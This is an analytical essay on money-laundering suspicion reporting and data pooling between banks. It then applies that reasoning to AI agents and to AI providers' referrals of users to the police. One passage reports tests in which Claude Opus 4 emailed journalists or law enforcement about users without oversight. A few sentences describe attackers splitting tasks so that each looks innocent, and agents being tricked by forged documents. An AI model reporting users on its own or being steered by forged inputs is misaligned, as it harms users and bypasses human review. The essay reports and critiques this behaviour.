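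EU legislators compromised in 2024 with Article 75, which lets banks share information about a customer only when they have some reason to single that customer out. This protects most honest customers, but it also protects launderers who split their money well enough that no bank has such a reason.

### When other banks copy a mistake

Suppose the florist has lost the receipts for the weddings she supplied. Her bank files a SAR and closes her account to be safe, although it hasn't proved any wrongdoing. The American, British and Singaporean schemes each give a bank some way to warn other banks, which may then turn her away.

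When banks share their decisions, one bank's mistake can shut an honest customer out of other banks too. Suppose each bank wrongly turns away one in every 1,000 honest customers, so the first bank turns away 1,000 out of a million. If a second bank makes its own decisions about those 1,000 people, and its errors are independent of the first bank's, it will turn away about one of them, whereas copying the first bank's decisions would exclude them all. Real banks look for similar red flags, so their mistakes overlap even without sharing, but a wrongly rejected customer still has a much better chance at a bank that judges them afresh.

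The confidentiality rules make the mistake hard to correct. The florist can't learn about the SAR or successfully sue over it, and her bank doesn't have to tell her that it has warned others. Without knowing which deposits raised suspicion, she could spend months producing receipts for the wrong ones.

When the private bank Coutts closed the politician Nigel Farage's accounts in 2023, he could contest the decision because he could read the reasons for it. He used data protection law to obtain internal documents, which showed that the bank had discussed his political views. The head of Coutts's parent company resigned. A customer whom a bank has reported for suspected laundering usually can't read the bank's reasons, since British law makes it an offence to tip her off.

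In the Netherlands, the same bill would have required banks to ask a higher-risk applicant's previous bank about "integrity risks". Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies consultatieversie voorstel voor de wet plan van aanpak witwassen* (2020) warned that an applicant could be labelled "unbankable", with no safeguard to undo the damage. In 2023 the authority said that the applicant's only recourse would be a slow and expensive court case. The legal right to a basic bank account would not necessarily help, because a bank can refuse one on anti-money-laundering grounds, and the right does not cover accounts for sole traders such as the florist.

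The burden may also fall unequally. Payments can reveal religion, ethnicity and political opinions, and the authority warned that profiling them could stigmatise people or discriminate against them. Someone who regularly sends money to relatives abroad may look unusual to software trained mostly on data from people who don't. The EDPB also expected worse "de-risking", which means dropping whole categories of customers to avoid a risk instead of managing it.

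These are regulators' warnings about proposed laws, not counts of people who lost their accounts. The EDPB asked for a rigorous assessment of how pooling affects de-risking, which suggests it lacked good numbers. Banks also close accounts because of their own suspicions, so a count of all closures would not show how many resulted from sharing.

American politicians have concentrated on banks that turn customers away over their political or religious beliefs or their lawful businesses. In August 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". It told bank regulators to look for banks that had done this, and to stop using "reputation risk" as a ground for criticising banks. The order would do little for the florist, whose bank misread her deposits rather than objecting to her politics.

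Defenders of sharing reply that a second bank should treat a warning as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Article 75, set out in the European Union's *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), makes this a legal duty. A bank may not rely solely on information it receives from others, and must assess it before making a decision that affects the customer. If the information contributes to a refusal, the bank must record that it came from a partnership. But investigating an alert costs large American banks roughly $150, so a bank that expects to earn less than that from a florist's account may find it cheaper to turn her away.

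### Seizing money because of a pattern

A launderer and an honest shopkeeper can make identical deposits. Between 2012 and 2014, the US agency IRS Criminal Investigation seized money from hundreds of people based only on deposits or withdrawals that looked like structuring. It mostly used civil forfeiture, which lets the government take property linked to an offence without convicting its owner.

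TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) is an audit of these seizures by the inspector general who oversees the tax agency. The auditors randomly sampled 306 of the 431 investigations and looked for evidence of where the money came from.

| What the auditors found | Investigations |
|---|---|
| Illegal source or other illegal activity | 26 |
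| Legal source, but a tax violation | 21 |
| Legal source and no other offence found | 231 |
| Not enough information to tell | 23 |
| Dropped because it did not belong in the audit | 5 |

In 252 of the 278 cases the auditors could classify, or 91 percent, the money came from legal sources. Most of the owners were businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as restaurants and gas stations. In the 231 cases with no other offence, the government kept $17.1 million.

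Investigators relied mainly on the pattern of transactions. Of 235 case files with usable documents, 209 listed transactions of between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also listed transactions above $10,000, which would be odd for someone trying to avoid a report. Agents nearly always interviewed the owner only after seizing the money. In 54 of the 229 interviews that the auditors could read, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, for example that an insurance policy limited how much cash the business could hold. The auditors found evidence in only 11 of those cases that agents had considered the explanation.

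Few owners fought back, and only one of the 252 cases involving legal money reached a judge's ruling. That owner won because the government had missed a filing deadline. The agencies involved also had a financial interest in seizures. State and local forces that helped could claim up to 80 percent of the proceeds, and were approved to receive $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases over fiscal years 2012 to 2015.

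The tax agency correctly objected that structuring is illegal even when the money does not come from crime. In 141 of the 229 interviews, or 62 percent, the owner knew that large cash transactions required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying under $10,000. The pattern of transactions under $10,000 was therefore a fairly good sign of structuring. But only 47 of the 278 classified cases, or 17 percent, involved another offence, so it was a poor sign of other crimes.

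The audit doesn't show what share of all structurers are otherwise honest. It covered only cases in which structuring was the main legal ground for a civil seizure, and prosecutors with evidence of drug dealing would often have used other laws. The auditors also counted money as legal when they found no evidence of crime, and investigators may not have looked hard.

In October 2014, while the press was preparing to expose its seizures, IRS Criminal Investigation adopted a policy of no longer seizing legally earned money for structuring alone unless the circumstances were exceptional. The number of investigations with civil seizures for structuring, whether or not the money was legally earned, fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. The agency later sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and Congress put a similar limit into law in 2019.

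Splitting transactions is a reason to ask questions, but it does not establish an underlying crime, even where the splitting is itself illegal. For AI agents, splitting is even weaker evidence of a crime, because dividing work among them is normal and lawful.

### The FinCEN Files

Any central archive can leak. In September 2020, BuzzFeed News and more than 100 other news organisations published the FinCEN Files, an investigation based partly on a large collection of leaked SARs. Earlier that year, a senior FinCEN adviser had pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose SARs to a reporter. Her job gave her access, so strong defences against hackers would not have stopped her.

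The leak had public benefits. Taggart reports in *Suspicious Activity Reports Were At The Heart Of The FinCEN Files* that experts complain a bank can flag a suspicious transaction, process it anyway and keep the profit, with very little risk of prosecution. But a SAR records an untested suspicion, and the person it names has had no chance to respond. If a newspaper publishes it, that person may learn of the report and lose their reputation on the same day. A leak from a pool of ordinary payments would expose many more people, including those no bank ever suspected.

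### Safeguards for pooled data

De Mello Barreto suggests several safeguards for monitoring the users of AI systems, and most of them would suit pooled bank records too. One is a purpose limit, a law that forbids the police to use the data for anything except the serious crimes that justified collecting it, even if they find evidence of something else. This addresses the Dutch authority's fear that later governments would use a laundering database to enforce tax law or sanctions, but only if those governments keep the limit in place.

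He also suggests deleting data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserves it. Deletion limits what can leak, but judging by GAO's tracing of currency transaction reports, a three-year limit would have destroyed about a quarter of the reports that somebody opened within nine years.

A right to challenge is harder to design, because a bank that had to explain its suspicion to an honest florist would also have to explain it to a launderer. An independent reviewer could read the file on the florist's behalf and order the bank to correct it. De Mello Barreto would let people sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data, which would narrow the protection banks now have. The EDPB and the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority announced in July 2026 that they would write joint guidelines on Article 75 partnerships. They plan to consult on a draft in the first half of 2027. Sharing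 can begin on 10 July that year, so banks may have little time to adapt.

Encrypted matching could reduce how much the banks reveal in the first place. Two banks might each list the customers who made several cash deposits just under $10,000 that week, and compare the lists as follows:

1. Each bank scrambles the identifiers on its list with a secret key and sends the result to the other.
2. Each bank scrambles the list it received again, with its own key.
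3. The method gives the same result whichever key comes first, so a customer on both lists produces the same final code. The banks compare the codes and learn only which customers they have in common.

Comparing the banks' encrypted lists would find the man with 90,000 dollars without revealing the rest of either list. It would also find the owner of two busy restaurants who uses a different bank for each. Encryption protects people who don't match, but it doesn't show whether a match is innocent. The comparison also works only if the banks hold the same identifier for the same person, so it would miss a launderer who uses a friend's account.

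The last safeguard would require investigators to get a judge's approval before a bank reveals the name behind a match. This would give critics part of what they want from a warrant while still letting the software search for patterns. But the structuring seizures show that a judge's approval can offer little protection. Investigators had a seizure warrant in 282 of the 301 cases that the auditors reviewed. The judges saw lists of suspicious-looking deposits and almost never heard the owner's explanation. To judge a match better, they would need to know how many honest customers fit the same pattern, which the banks would have to measure first.

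## Does pooled data find schemes that single institutions miss?

Pooling customers' data means giving up some privacy, and how much is worth giving up depends partly on how many more launderers pooling catches. Tests on artificial data suggest it catches more, but the gain ranges from modest to very large depending on what the testers compared it with. Programmes that pool real customers' records have published almost no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how well they work.

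### How weak clues add up

Suppose the odds that a customer is laundering money are 1 to 1,000, and the bank sees a type of payment that is twice as likely in a laundering scheme as in honest business. The odds are now 2 to 1,000. The customer is still almost certainly honest, so an analyst who opened the file would probably be wasting her time.

If ten such clues are independent, they double the odds ten times, raising them to 1,024 to 1,000, a probability of about 51 percent. But if five banks hold two clues each, each bank sees odds of only 4 to 1,000, or 0.4 percent. Pooling can therefore turn evidence that no bank would act on into a good reason to investigate.

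The calculation works only if somebody knows that the ten steps belong together. A thousand steps contain about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten. If 40 percent of honest steps show the clue, about 400 of 1,000 honest steps will, and those 400 form more than 10¹⁹ groups of ten in which every step looks suspicious. The starting odds of 1 to 1,000 were for one customer's steps. They would be far worse for ten steps picked at random, and software that searched every possible group would flag almost nothing but coincidences.

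Clues from honest businesses also often aren't independent. A restaurant that deposits 9,000 dollars on Tuesday will probably deposit a similar amount on Thursday, so the second deposit adds little to what the bank already knew. If the restaurant's ten deposits provide only as much evidence as three independent clues, the odds are 8 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.8 percent. Software that counted them as ten independent clues would put the probability at 51 percent. Pooling can make this mistake more common, because it also brings together the linked payments of honest firms that use several banks.

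### Finding the steps that belong together

A shared identifier greatly reduces the number of groups to check. If the thousand steps belong to 100 customers with ten steps each, and every record carries a taxpayer number, there are only 100 groups. Pooling would catch the man with 90,000 dollars this way, unless he used friends' accounts.

Payments also link accounts. In a transaction graph, each account is a point and each payment is a line from one point to another, so software can follow money from person to person. If every account pays 20 others, 8,000 routes of three payments start from each account. Most are irrelevant, but the software can keep only those in which nearly all the money moves on within a day. It can also look for shapes, such as a "fan-in", where many accounts pay one, or a "fan-out", where one account pays many.

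Honest businesses produce the same shapes. A payroll is a fan-out and a landlord collecting rent produces a fan-in, so the software has to combine the shape with other clues, such as how old the accounts are and how quickly they empty. One option is a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that scores each account using information about the accounts it deals with. After one round of calculation, the score reflects an account's immediate neighbours, and after two it also reflects their neighbours. A bank that runs such a model only on its own records cannot follow the money once it reaches another bank.

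Cash deposits don't create links between accounts in a transaction graph. The graph can show where the man sent his 90,000 dollars after depositing it, but it can't connect the deposits to each other.

### Why the tests use artificial data

Testing any of this on real records is difficult because banks generally can't release them and nobody knows which customers in them are launderers. In *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*, Altman, Blanuša and colleagues (2023) got around both problems by building a simulator that generates payments between imaginary account holders, some of whom launder money. They calibrated it to match real transactions as closely as they could and published the resulting datasets so that researchers could compare detection models on the same payments.

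Altman and colleagues point out an advantage of artificial data, which is that every laundering payment is correctly labeled, whereas in real data many go undetected. A tester can therefore count the launderers that a model missed, which no bank can do. But the designers also decide how the launderers behave, so a model may do well at finding the schemes they imagined and badly at finding the ones criminals use.

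The public datasets allow fair comparisons between models, but they don't by themselves show what pooling adds. Measuring that requires running similar software on one bank's records and on several banks' records, then comparing the results.

### Project Aurora

The BIS Innovation Hub develops technology for central banks and is part of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses across 29 financial institutions in six countries. The designers included two kinds of laundering. In one, money passed through several layers of accounts at different institutions, and the people who moved it took a small cut at each layer. The other began with cash deposits below the reporting threshold.

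In Aurora's headline result, pooled monitoring found up to three times as many launderers as rules applied at one institution, with up to 80 percent fewer false alarms. The pooled version also replaced fixed rules with machine learning, so the table separates the effects of the two changes. Its last column converts Aurora's percentages into counts of false alarms, assuming 1,000 under single-institution rules.

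| Monitoring | Launderers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, one institution | Up to 25% | 1,000 |
| Machine learning, one institution | More than 50% | About 600 |
| Machine learning, records pooled within each country | About 60% | A little over 200 |
| Machine learning, records pooled across countries | About 75% | About 200 |
| Federated learning, no records pooled | Just under 70% | About 600 |

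Better software at a single institution doubled the share of launderers found. Pooling data across countries then raised that share from more than 50 percent to about 75 percent, a large gain but at most one and a half times as many. Pooling also removed about two-thirds of the remaining false alarms. Aurora did not hold false alarms equal, but they fell while detection rose, so the pooled models did not find more launderers simply by flagging more people.

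Even the threefold figure is slightly uncertain. Another design, which pooled records within each country and shared only model updates across borders, found 70 percent. Aurora's summary describes this as "almost twice as many" as the single-institution rules found, but it is nearly three times as many if those rules found 25 percent.

The pooled records in these results had some privacy protection. The team first tried to encrypt everything in a way that still allowed calculations, but the encrypted data were too large to handle. Instead they encrypted account identifiers and added random noise to the payment data. This seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly, since a model given unprotected data from all six countries found about 80 percent of the launderers. The noise and encryption don't guarantee anonymity, because someone with the decryption key or outside information might still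 identify a customer.

Federated learning goes further and leaves the records where they are. It trains a joint model as follows:

1. A central server sends every bank a copy of the same model.
2. Each bank trains its copy on its own customers' records.
3. The banks send back the changes to the model, but not the records.
4. The server combines the changes into an improved model, and the process repeats.

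Federated learning gives each bank a model that reflects what laundering looked like at all of them, but each bank still applies that model only to its own records. In Project Aurora, federated learning found more launderers than single-institution models did, but it produced about as many false alarms and could miss the connections between launderers at different banks. It helps a bank recognise a suspicious account, but it is of little help if a scheme is split so well that almost nothing in any one bank's records looks suspicious.

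Aurora's design also favored pooling. The team chose two laundering methods that were "ideal for demonstrating the objectives of the project", and both spread money over many accounts. No scheme lasted more than 14 days. Records were complete and in the same format at every institution, which would make linking them far easier than it is in practice. The team also assumed that launderers' methods stay the same over time.

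### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha*, a later and stricter test by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, simulated a year of British consumer payments, with 308 million transactions between 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. The simulation included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, which involved 1 percent of the accounts.

Many payments between banks already pass through a payment system whose operator can see both ends, so Hertha did not require the banks to pool their records. In the test, the operator saw only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a code for each account. It calculated a risk score for every account and sent the scores to the banks, which used them alongside what they knew about their own customers.

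All three versions used the same kind of machine-learning model. Each flagged 1 percent of accounts, so none could find more launderers just by flagging more accounts. The table shows the share of criminal accounts each version found.

| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New to the model | 33% | 31% | 41% |
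| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The gain from sharing was five percentage points overall. If 1,000 of 100,000 accounts were criminal and the banks flagged 1,000 accounts, they would be right about 440 times working alone and about 490 times with the payment system's help. False alarms would fall from about 560 to 510. The BIS Innovation Hub calls this a "material, but small improvement", which seems fair.

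The payment system's scores helped much more than average with schemes that involved many accounts at many banks, and they doubled the accuracy of detection for some of them. They helped less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed electronic payments with cash. When a scheme runs mostly through one bank, that bank already has enough evidence to detect it, so it isn't surprising that the extra data added little.

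Sharing probably helped less in Hertha than in Aurora because of how the two tests were set up. Hertha's banks already had good machine-learning models and knew a lot about their customers, so sharing had less to add. The payment system's operator also had only a few facts about each payment, while Aurora's pooled model had everything that Aurora's banks had. On schemes new to the model, switching to a more advanced model again helped more than sharing did. Sharing raised the banks' average precision, a combined measure of how many launderers a model finds and how many of its flags are right, from 0.12 to 0.15, while the more advanced model raised it to 0.24.

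The project's banks did best when their models could learn from the results of past investigations when to rely on the payment system's score. Taking the higher of the two scores worked less well. The project also found that software needs examples of confirmed laundering. A model that had none and looked for unusual accounts found 6 percent of the criminal accounts, and 92 to 95 percent of its flags were wrong. A model trained on past cases found 39 percent. American banks rarely find out what happened to their suspicion reports, so they would have trouble supplying either the investigation results or the examples for such a system.

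### Swift's trial

Swift runs the messaging network that banks use for international payments. Swift (2025) reported a trial of federated learning with 13 financial institutions and ten million artificial transactions. The joint model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

Swift's announcement gives no figure for false alarms, so it's hard to judge how good that result is. A model can find twice as many frauds just by flagging more payments, including far more legitimate ones, as with the looser monitoring rule for launderers.

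The comparison also gave the joint model more data to learn from. A small bank would benefit from that, but a very large bank might already have enough examples. Federated learning doesn't connect payments at different banks, so the result is better evidence about recognising familiar frauds than about piecing together a split scheme. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions, which would be a much more useful test.

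### What live pooling has found

The Dutch monitoring company, TMNL, should have provided the best evidence, because it searched real payments for patterns across banks. The five banks together handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*, but TMNL received only business customers' data.

But there seems to be no public count of the schemes TMNL found. i-AML's *Information Technology Sharing Tools for Bank Institutions to Detect Financial Crimes* described the company as "tight-lipped about initial results". Norbert Siegers, who worked there, discussed its impact in the journal article *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2024). The abstract refers to successful implementation and calls for more use of machine learning, but gives no detection figures.

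Publishing what the software caught might help launderers avoid it, which could be a good reason for this silence, but a total would give little away. When the banks decided to wind TMNL down in July 2024, O'Donoghue (2024), in *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*, reported widespread shock among people who work against financial crime in Europe. They may have been right that Europe was losing something valuable, but the public had no figures to judge by.

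TMNL's alerts could have been more precise than ordinary monitoring even if most of them were false alarms. NVB, the Dutch banks' association, says about 95 percent of the signals from banks' own systems are false alarms. Dutch banks still sent 553,327 reports to the national financial intelligence unit in 2022, several times the 68,000 a year that the data protection authority cited. The unit declared 51,939 reports suspicious that year, or about 9 percent of the banks' total if all of them came from banks. If TMNL's alerts were right 15 percent of the time, they would have been about three times as precise as the banks' own.

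Singapore has released slightly more about COSMIC, its platform for sharing details of customers who show enough red flags. According to Fintech News Singapore, the shared information has led banks to file additional suspicious transaction reports and close a significant number of accounts. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) adds that the platform has helped banks identify suspicious networks and that the regulator will bring in more large banks over the next two years.

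These are leads and precautions, not proven crimes. An additional report means only that a bank became more suspicious after hearing from another bank. A closed account is even weaker evidence, since a bank can close one without proving anything. The reports also don't show how many of these customers the banks would have caught anyway.

Some successful American prosecutions have used section 314(a) searches. Those searches start from a suspect's name, so these cases don't show that pooled records can find a launderer whom nobody suspected.

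### Where launderers go next

Launderers who learn about a pool can avoid its members. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025), the abstract of a talk about the British data firm Jaywing, says that when one institution strengthens its defences, criminals move to less secure ones, often small banks, payment firms and other financial technology companies. Jaywing has run a fraud-data programme for major banks since 2004, so it should know something about this. But it has an interest in persuading banks to share, and the abstract offers no data.

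The idea is plausible anyway, because laundering networks took advantage of TD Bank's unmonitored accounts. Surprisingly little movement would cancel a gain as small as Hertha's. Suppose 1,000 launderers use a group of banks that catches 44 percent of them, and pooling raises this to 49 percent. If 130 of the launderers leave for institutions that catch 10 percent, the total caught falls to about 439, slightly below the 440 caught before pooling.

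Leaving also creates problems for the launderer. A small payment firm may not accept much cash, and large sums stand out more where there are few customers. Some launderers would give up, and others would lose time and money. Pooling data across a payment system would be harder to avoid than pooling among five banks, because it covers every institution that uses the system. Launderers could still use cash, cryptocurrency or a bank abroad, none of which Hertha's payment system could track.

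Launderers can also stay where they are and change their methods. In Hertha, banks working alone found 52 percent of criminal accounts in familiar schemes, but banks with the payment system's help found only 41 percent in new ones. Launderers who switched to a new scheme when the banks started sharing would therefore have had a smaller share of their accounts found than before. Some of the difference may be because the three types of scheme that the testers held back were harder to spot anyway. Sharing helped more with new schemes than with old ones, so it would have reduced the advantage of inventing them.

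### A trial that would settle it

After Aurora, the BIS Innovation Hub concluded that real-world testing was essential. The easiest such test would be to run the same software on old bank records, but this would probably underestimate how much pooling helps. Old records identify only the launderers who were caught, usually because one bank found them suspicious. If the software correctly flagged a scheme in pooled data that every bank had missed, the records would still list its members as honest customers, so testers would count the detection as a false alarm.

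Investigators would therefore have to look into new alerts. A fair trial would run the same type of model on each bank's own records and on the pooled records, with both versions producing the same number of alerts. Investigators would review a random mix of alerts from both versions. They would need the same access to other banks' records for every alert, or the pooled alerts might look better only because investigators had more to read. They should also review a random sample of customers whom neither version flagged, to estimate how many launderers both missed. That sample would need to be large because launderers are rare.

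The first stage need not be very expensive. If 5 percent of ordinary alerts are correct, as the Dutch figure suggests, and 7.5 percent of pooled alerts are, then reviewing about 1,500 of each would give the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. At about $150 per alert, the figure from the American banks' survey, the reviews would cost roughly $450,000. They would probably cost more than that because they would be more thorough than those in the survey, and building the pool would cost much more.

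Regulators could measure displacement by letting banks join the pool in a random order and tracking suspicious activity at the banks still waiting and at institutions that will never join. If suspicious activity fell inside the pool and rose by a similar amount outside it, the launderers would have moved rather than stopped. The outside institutions would have to keep their monitoring unchanged throughout, because better monitoring would also produce more alerts.

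An analyst's opinion that an alert is correct does not prove a crime. To get that proof, police would have to pursue the cases and record which alerts contributed to each arrest, charge and conviction. The UK's National Crime Agency is well placed to do this through its data project with banks, because it investigates serious crime itself and can follow a lead to court. The results would take years, and the agency would also have to track the cases that came to nothing.

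## Suspicion rules for AI agents and the companies that run them

A suspicion rule is easier to write for AI than a rule for pooling information, because one company can act on what it already sees without agreeing with others on what to share. Several politicians and lawyers proposed a suspicion rule after a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, with users who threaten violence in mind. Such a rule is harder to apply to a split scheme, because whoever handles one step has very little to be suspicious about.

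### Refusing, alerting and referring

A suspicion rule could require three different things. An agent can refuse a task. It can alert its provider or its operator (the business that deployed it). Or the provider's staff can make a referral, passing the user's details to the police or another authority. Each would work differently against the purchasing manager who used three agents to bill his own employer for repairs that nobody did.

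The agent that registers his company has no record of where he works, and many employees run a lawful business on the side. The invoice agent might find ten bills for exactly 9,000 dollars odd, but a firm that charges a flat rate would send the same bills. The payment agent has the most grounds for suspicion: ten identical bills, a payee the employer has never paid before, and one manager who approved everything.

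Suppose each agent has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the same odds the five banks had of filing a report. If the manager gave up at the first refusal, the three agents would stop him 27 percent of the time. But if he is willing to try up to three suppliers each for the registration and the invoices, and they decide independently, refusals on those two tasks would stop him only about 0.2 percent of the time. He can't replace the payment agent, because it belongs to his employer. The overall chance of stopping him is therefore about 10 percent, nearly all of it from the payment agent.

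So refusals protect best where the user can't choose the agent. They also leave no record for an investigator, whereas a bank that turns away a suspicious deposit may still have to report the attempt. A manager whose invoice agent refuses a request also learns what to leave out of the next one.

An alert leaves a record, but it has to go to the right person. The manager is the customer of the registration and invoice agents, so an alert from either agent to its customer would only warn him. It would have to go to the provider, which has little more information than the agent did. The payment agent looks like much the best place for a suspicion rule in this example. Its operator is the manufacturer, which is the victim of the fraud. The manufacturer already owns the records, and its finance department can send someone to look at the boiler. The department can also hold the payment and ask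 another manager to approve the bills, without accusing anybody. If the alert is false, an honest contractor waits a few days for his money.

A referral to the police is the most serious of the three acts and the hardest to justify here, because an employee at the provider who read the registration agent's log would see only a man forming a company. The police would not find that tip useful.

Some models have contacted the authorities without waiting for their provider. In tests Anthropic published in May 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 emailed journalists or law enforcement about its users' apparent wrongdoing. The testers had given it the means to do so, told it to take initiative, and shown it flagrant wrongdoing. An agent in the invoice fraud would have far weaker evidence, and no person would check its judgement before it sent the message. Somebody could also use forged documents to trick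 such an agent into reporting an honest colleague.

### Adding up one customer's tasks

A US bank must add up cash deposits across all its branches if it knows the same person is behind them. An AI provider could do something similar with its own logs, without help from other companies. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a version of this for detecting potential violence. A message may seem harmless on its own but concerning as part of a pattern across several conversations, so the company's reviewers also consider a flagged user's behavior over time.

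Anthropic's November 2025 report on a cyber-espionage campaign described operators who split their work into parts that looked innocent on their own.

How much a provider could learn about the invoice fraud depends on where the manager runs his three tasks.

| Where the tasks run | What one company could put together | Would that expose the fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| Three unconnected providers | Nothing | No |
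| Registration and invoices on one account | A man formed a company and then billed for its work | Hardly, since most new businesses do this |
| Registration and invoices on two accounts at one provider | The same, if the provider knows that both accounts are his | Hardly |
| All three at one provider | The company's owner approves its bills | Yes, if the provider may compare two customers' records |
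| Payments only, checked against the employer's staff records | The payee's address or bank account belongs to an employee | Yes, unless he used a friend's |

Combining the company's registration with its invoices achieves very little, because the evidence that the owner approves the bills is split between two customers' records, his and his employer's. A provider that served both could find the match, but only by using one customer's data to investigate another. This is more like pooling two banks' records than adding up deposits at two branches of the same bank, and a business that hands over its accounts may well have a contract that forbids such use.

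A simpler option is for the employer to compare each new supplier's address and bank details with those of its own staff. An agent could do this for every payment without any information leaving the firm. This works because the victim happens to have both sets of records. If one agent wrote appeals for a fake charity and another set up the page that took donations, the victims would be strangers to each other and would have nothing to compare.

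A scheme may not even have a manager. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that AI agents that learn from and adapt to each other can produce fraud or market manipulation, sometimes without any person directing them. He cites scandals over collusion in algorithmic pricing as a real case of unlawful behaviour by interacting software. Alerting the operators could help in such cases, since each can switch off its own agent. A referral would help less, because there might be nobody to name.

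### The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025

Most of the public argument about referrals stems from the case of one ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar. The case shows how a provider decides whether to make a referral, which is the decision a suspicion rule would regulate, although it involved violence by one person rather than a split scheme.

OpenAI's automated system flagged her account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. About a dozen employees looked at what she had written, according to Van Dort's law journal article *Closing the Reporting Gap*. Some took her descriptions of gun violence as a sign that she might act and wanted to alert the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account without telling anyone outside.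 O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that staff "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. When her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for spotting banned users who return had missed her. The bank aggregation rule has the same weakness, but a bank has at least checked its customers' identities.

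OpenAI had already loosened its criteria by 26 February, the date of the letter. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will treat the risk as imminent, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

That suggests the old threshold was too high, but the new one will also catch people who would never have hurt anybody. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who spent hours with ChatGPT role-playing an attack on his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI did not report him either, and its employees knew of no violence he had committed since. Going by the published descriptions, his chats were at least as alarming as hers. Judging the new threshold requires knowing how many other banned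 accounts meet it, and the letter doesn't give that number.

A referral might not have prevented the shooting. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab points out that the police already knew Van Rootselaar well. They had answered several mental-health calls at her home, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Officers had also seized guns from the household, and the lawful owner then petitioned to get them back. OpenAI could also have told the police that she was describing gun violence to a chatbot, but we can only guess whether that would have changed what they did.

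### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. On 30 October 2026, it said it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter alone. At that pace it would make over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times as many as before. The multiple is uncertain because the older number comes from insiders and the newer one from the company, and they may not count the same things, but the increase is clearly large.

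OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company published little to support this. OpenAI did not say which countries received the referrals, how many concerned threats to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to particular statistics. A similar lack of data on outcomes has undermined the debate over bank reports for forty years. A company with a few hundred referrals can ask the police what happened to each one, which is impossible with 4.8 million SARs, so the data would be much easier to collect now.

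The outcomes reported in the press are mixed. OpenAI reported a Florida man to the FBI after he wrote to ChatGPT in March about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges that included written threats to kill, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*.

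Brazilian authorities accused a farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If true, the complaint is serious, because an investigator would need both sides of a conversation to tell a plan from a role-play.

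Anthropic has made referrals too. On 14 August 2026, a user in San Francisco threatened the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a chat with Claude and claimed to have bought a rifle. Anthropic called the police four days later, according to a local newspaper cited in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man said he had been joking, and the police had not arrested him by early September.

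In late September a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its staff read them, and the company reported her. She now faces a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude like a diary, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). Tom's Hardware also reports that in August the FBI alerted police in San Antonio to a man's chats with an Anthropic model about shooting at an elementary school.

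OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Anthropic's privacy policy instead lets it disclose information when it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Read literally, harm to property could include a $90,000 theft. But the policy permits disclosure without requiring it, and Brinsa complains that Anthropic has not published the threshold its staff apply. The referrals described in the press all concern threats of violence.

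### Sixty-two million flags a year

Software and reviewers sort through a vast number of conversations to produce a few hundred referrals. Suppose a provider has 1.2 billion weekly users and its software wrongly flags an illustrative 0.1 percent of them each week. That would produce 1.2 million false flags a week, or about 62 million a year, thirteen times the number of SARs that all American institutions filed in fiscal 2025.

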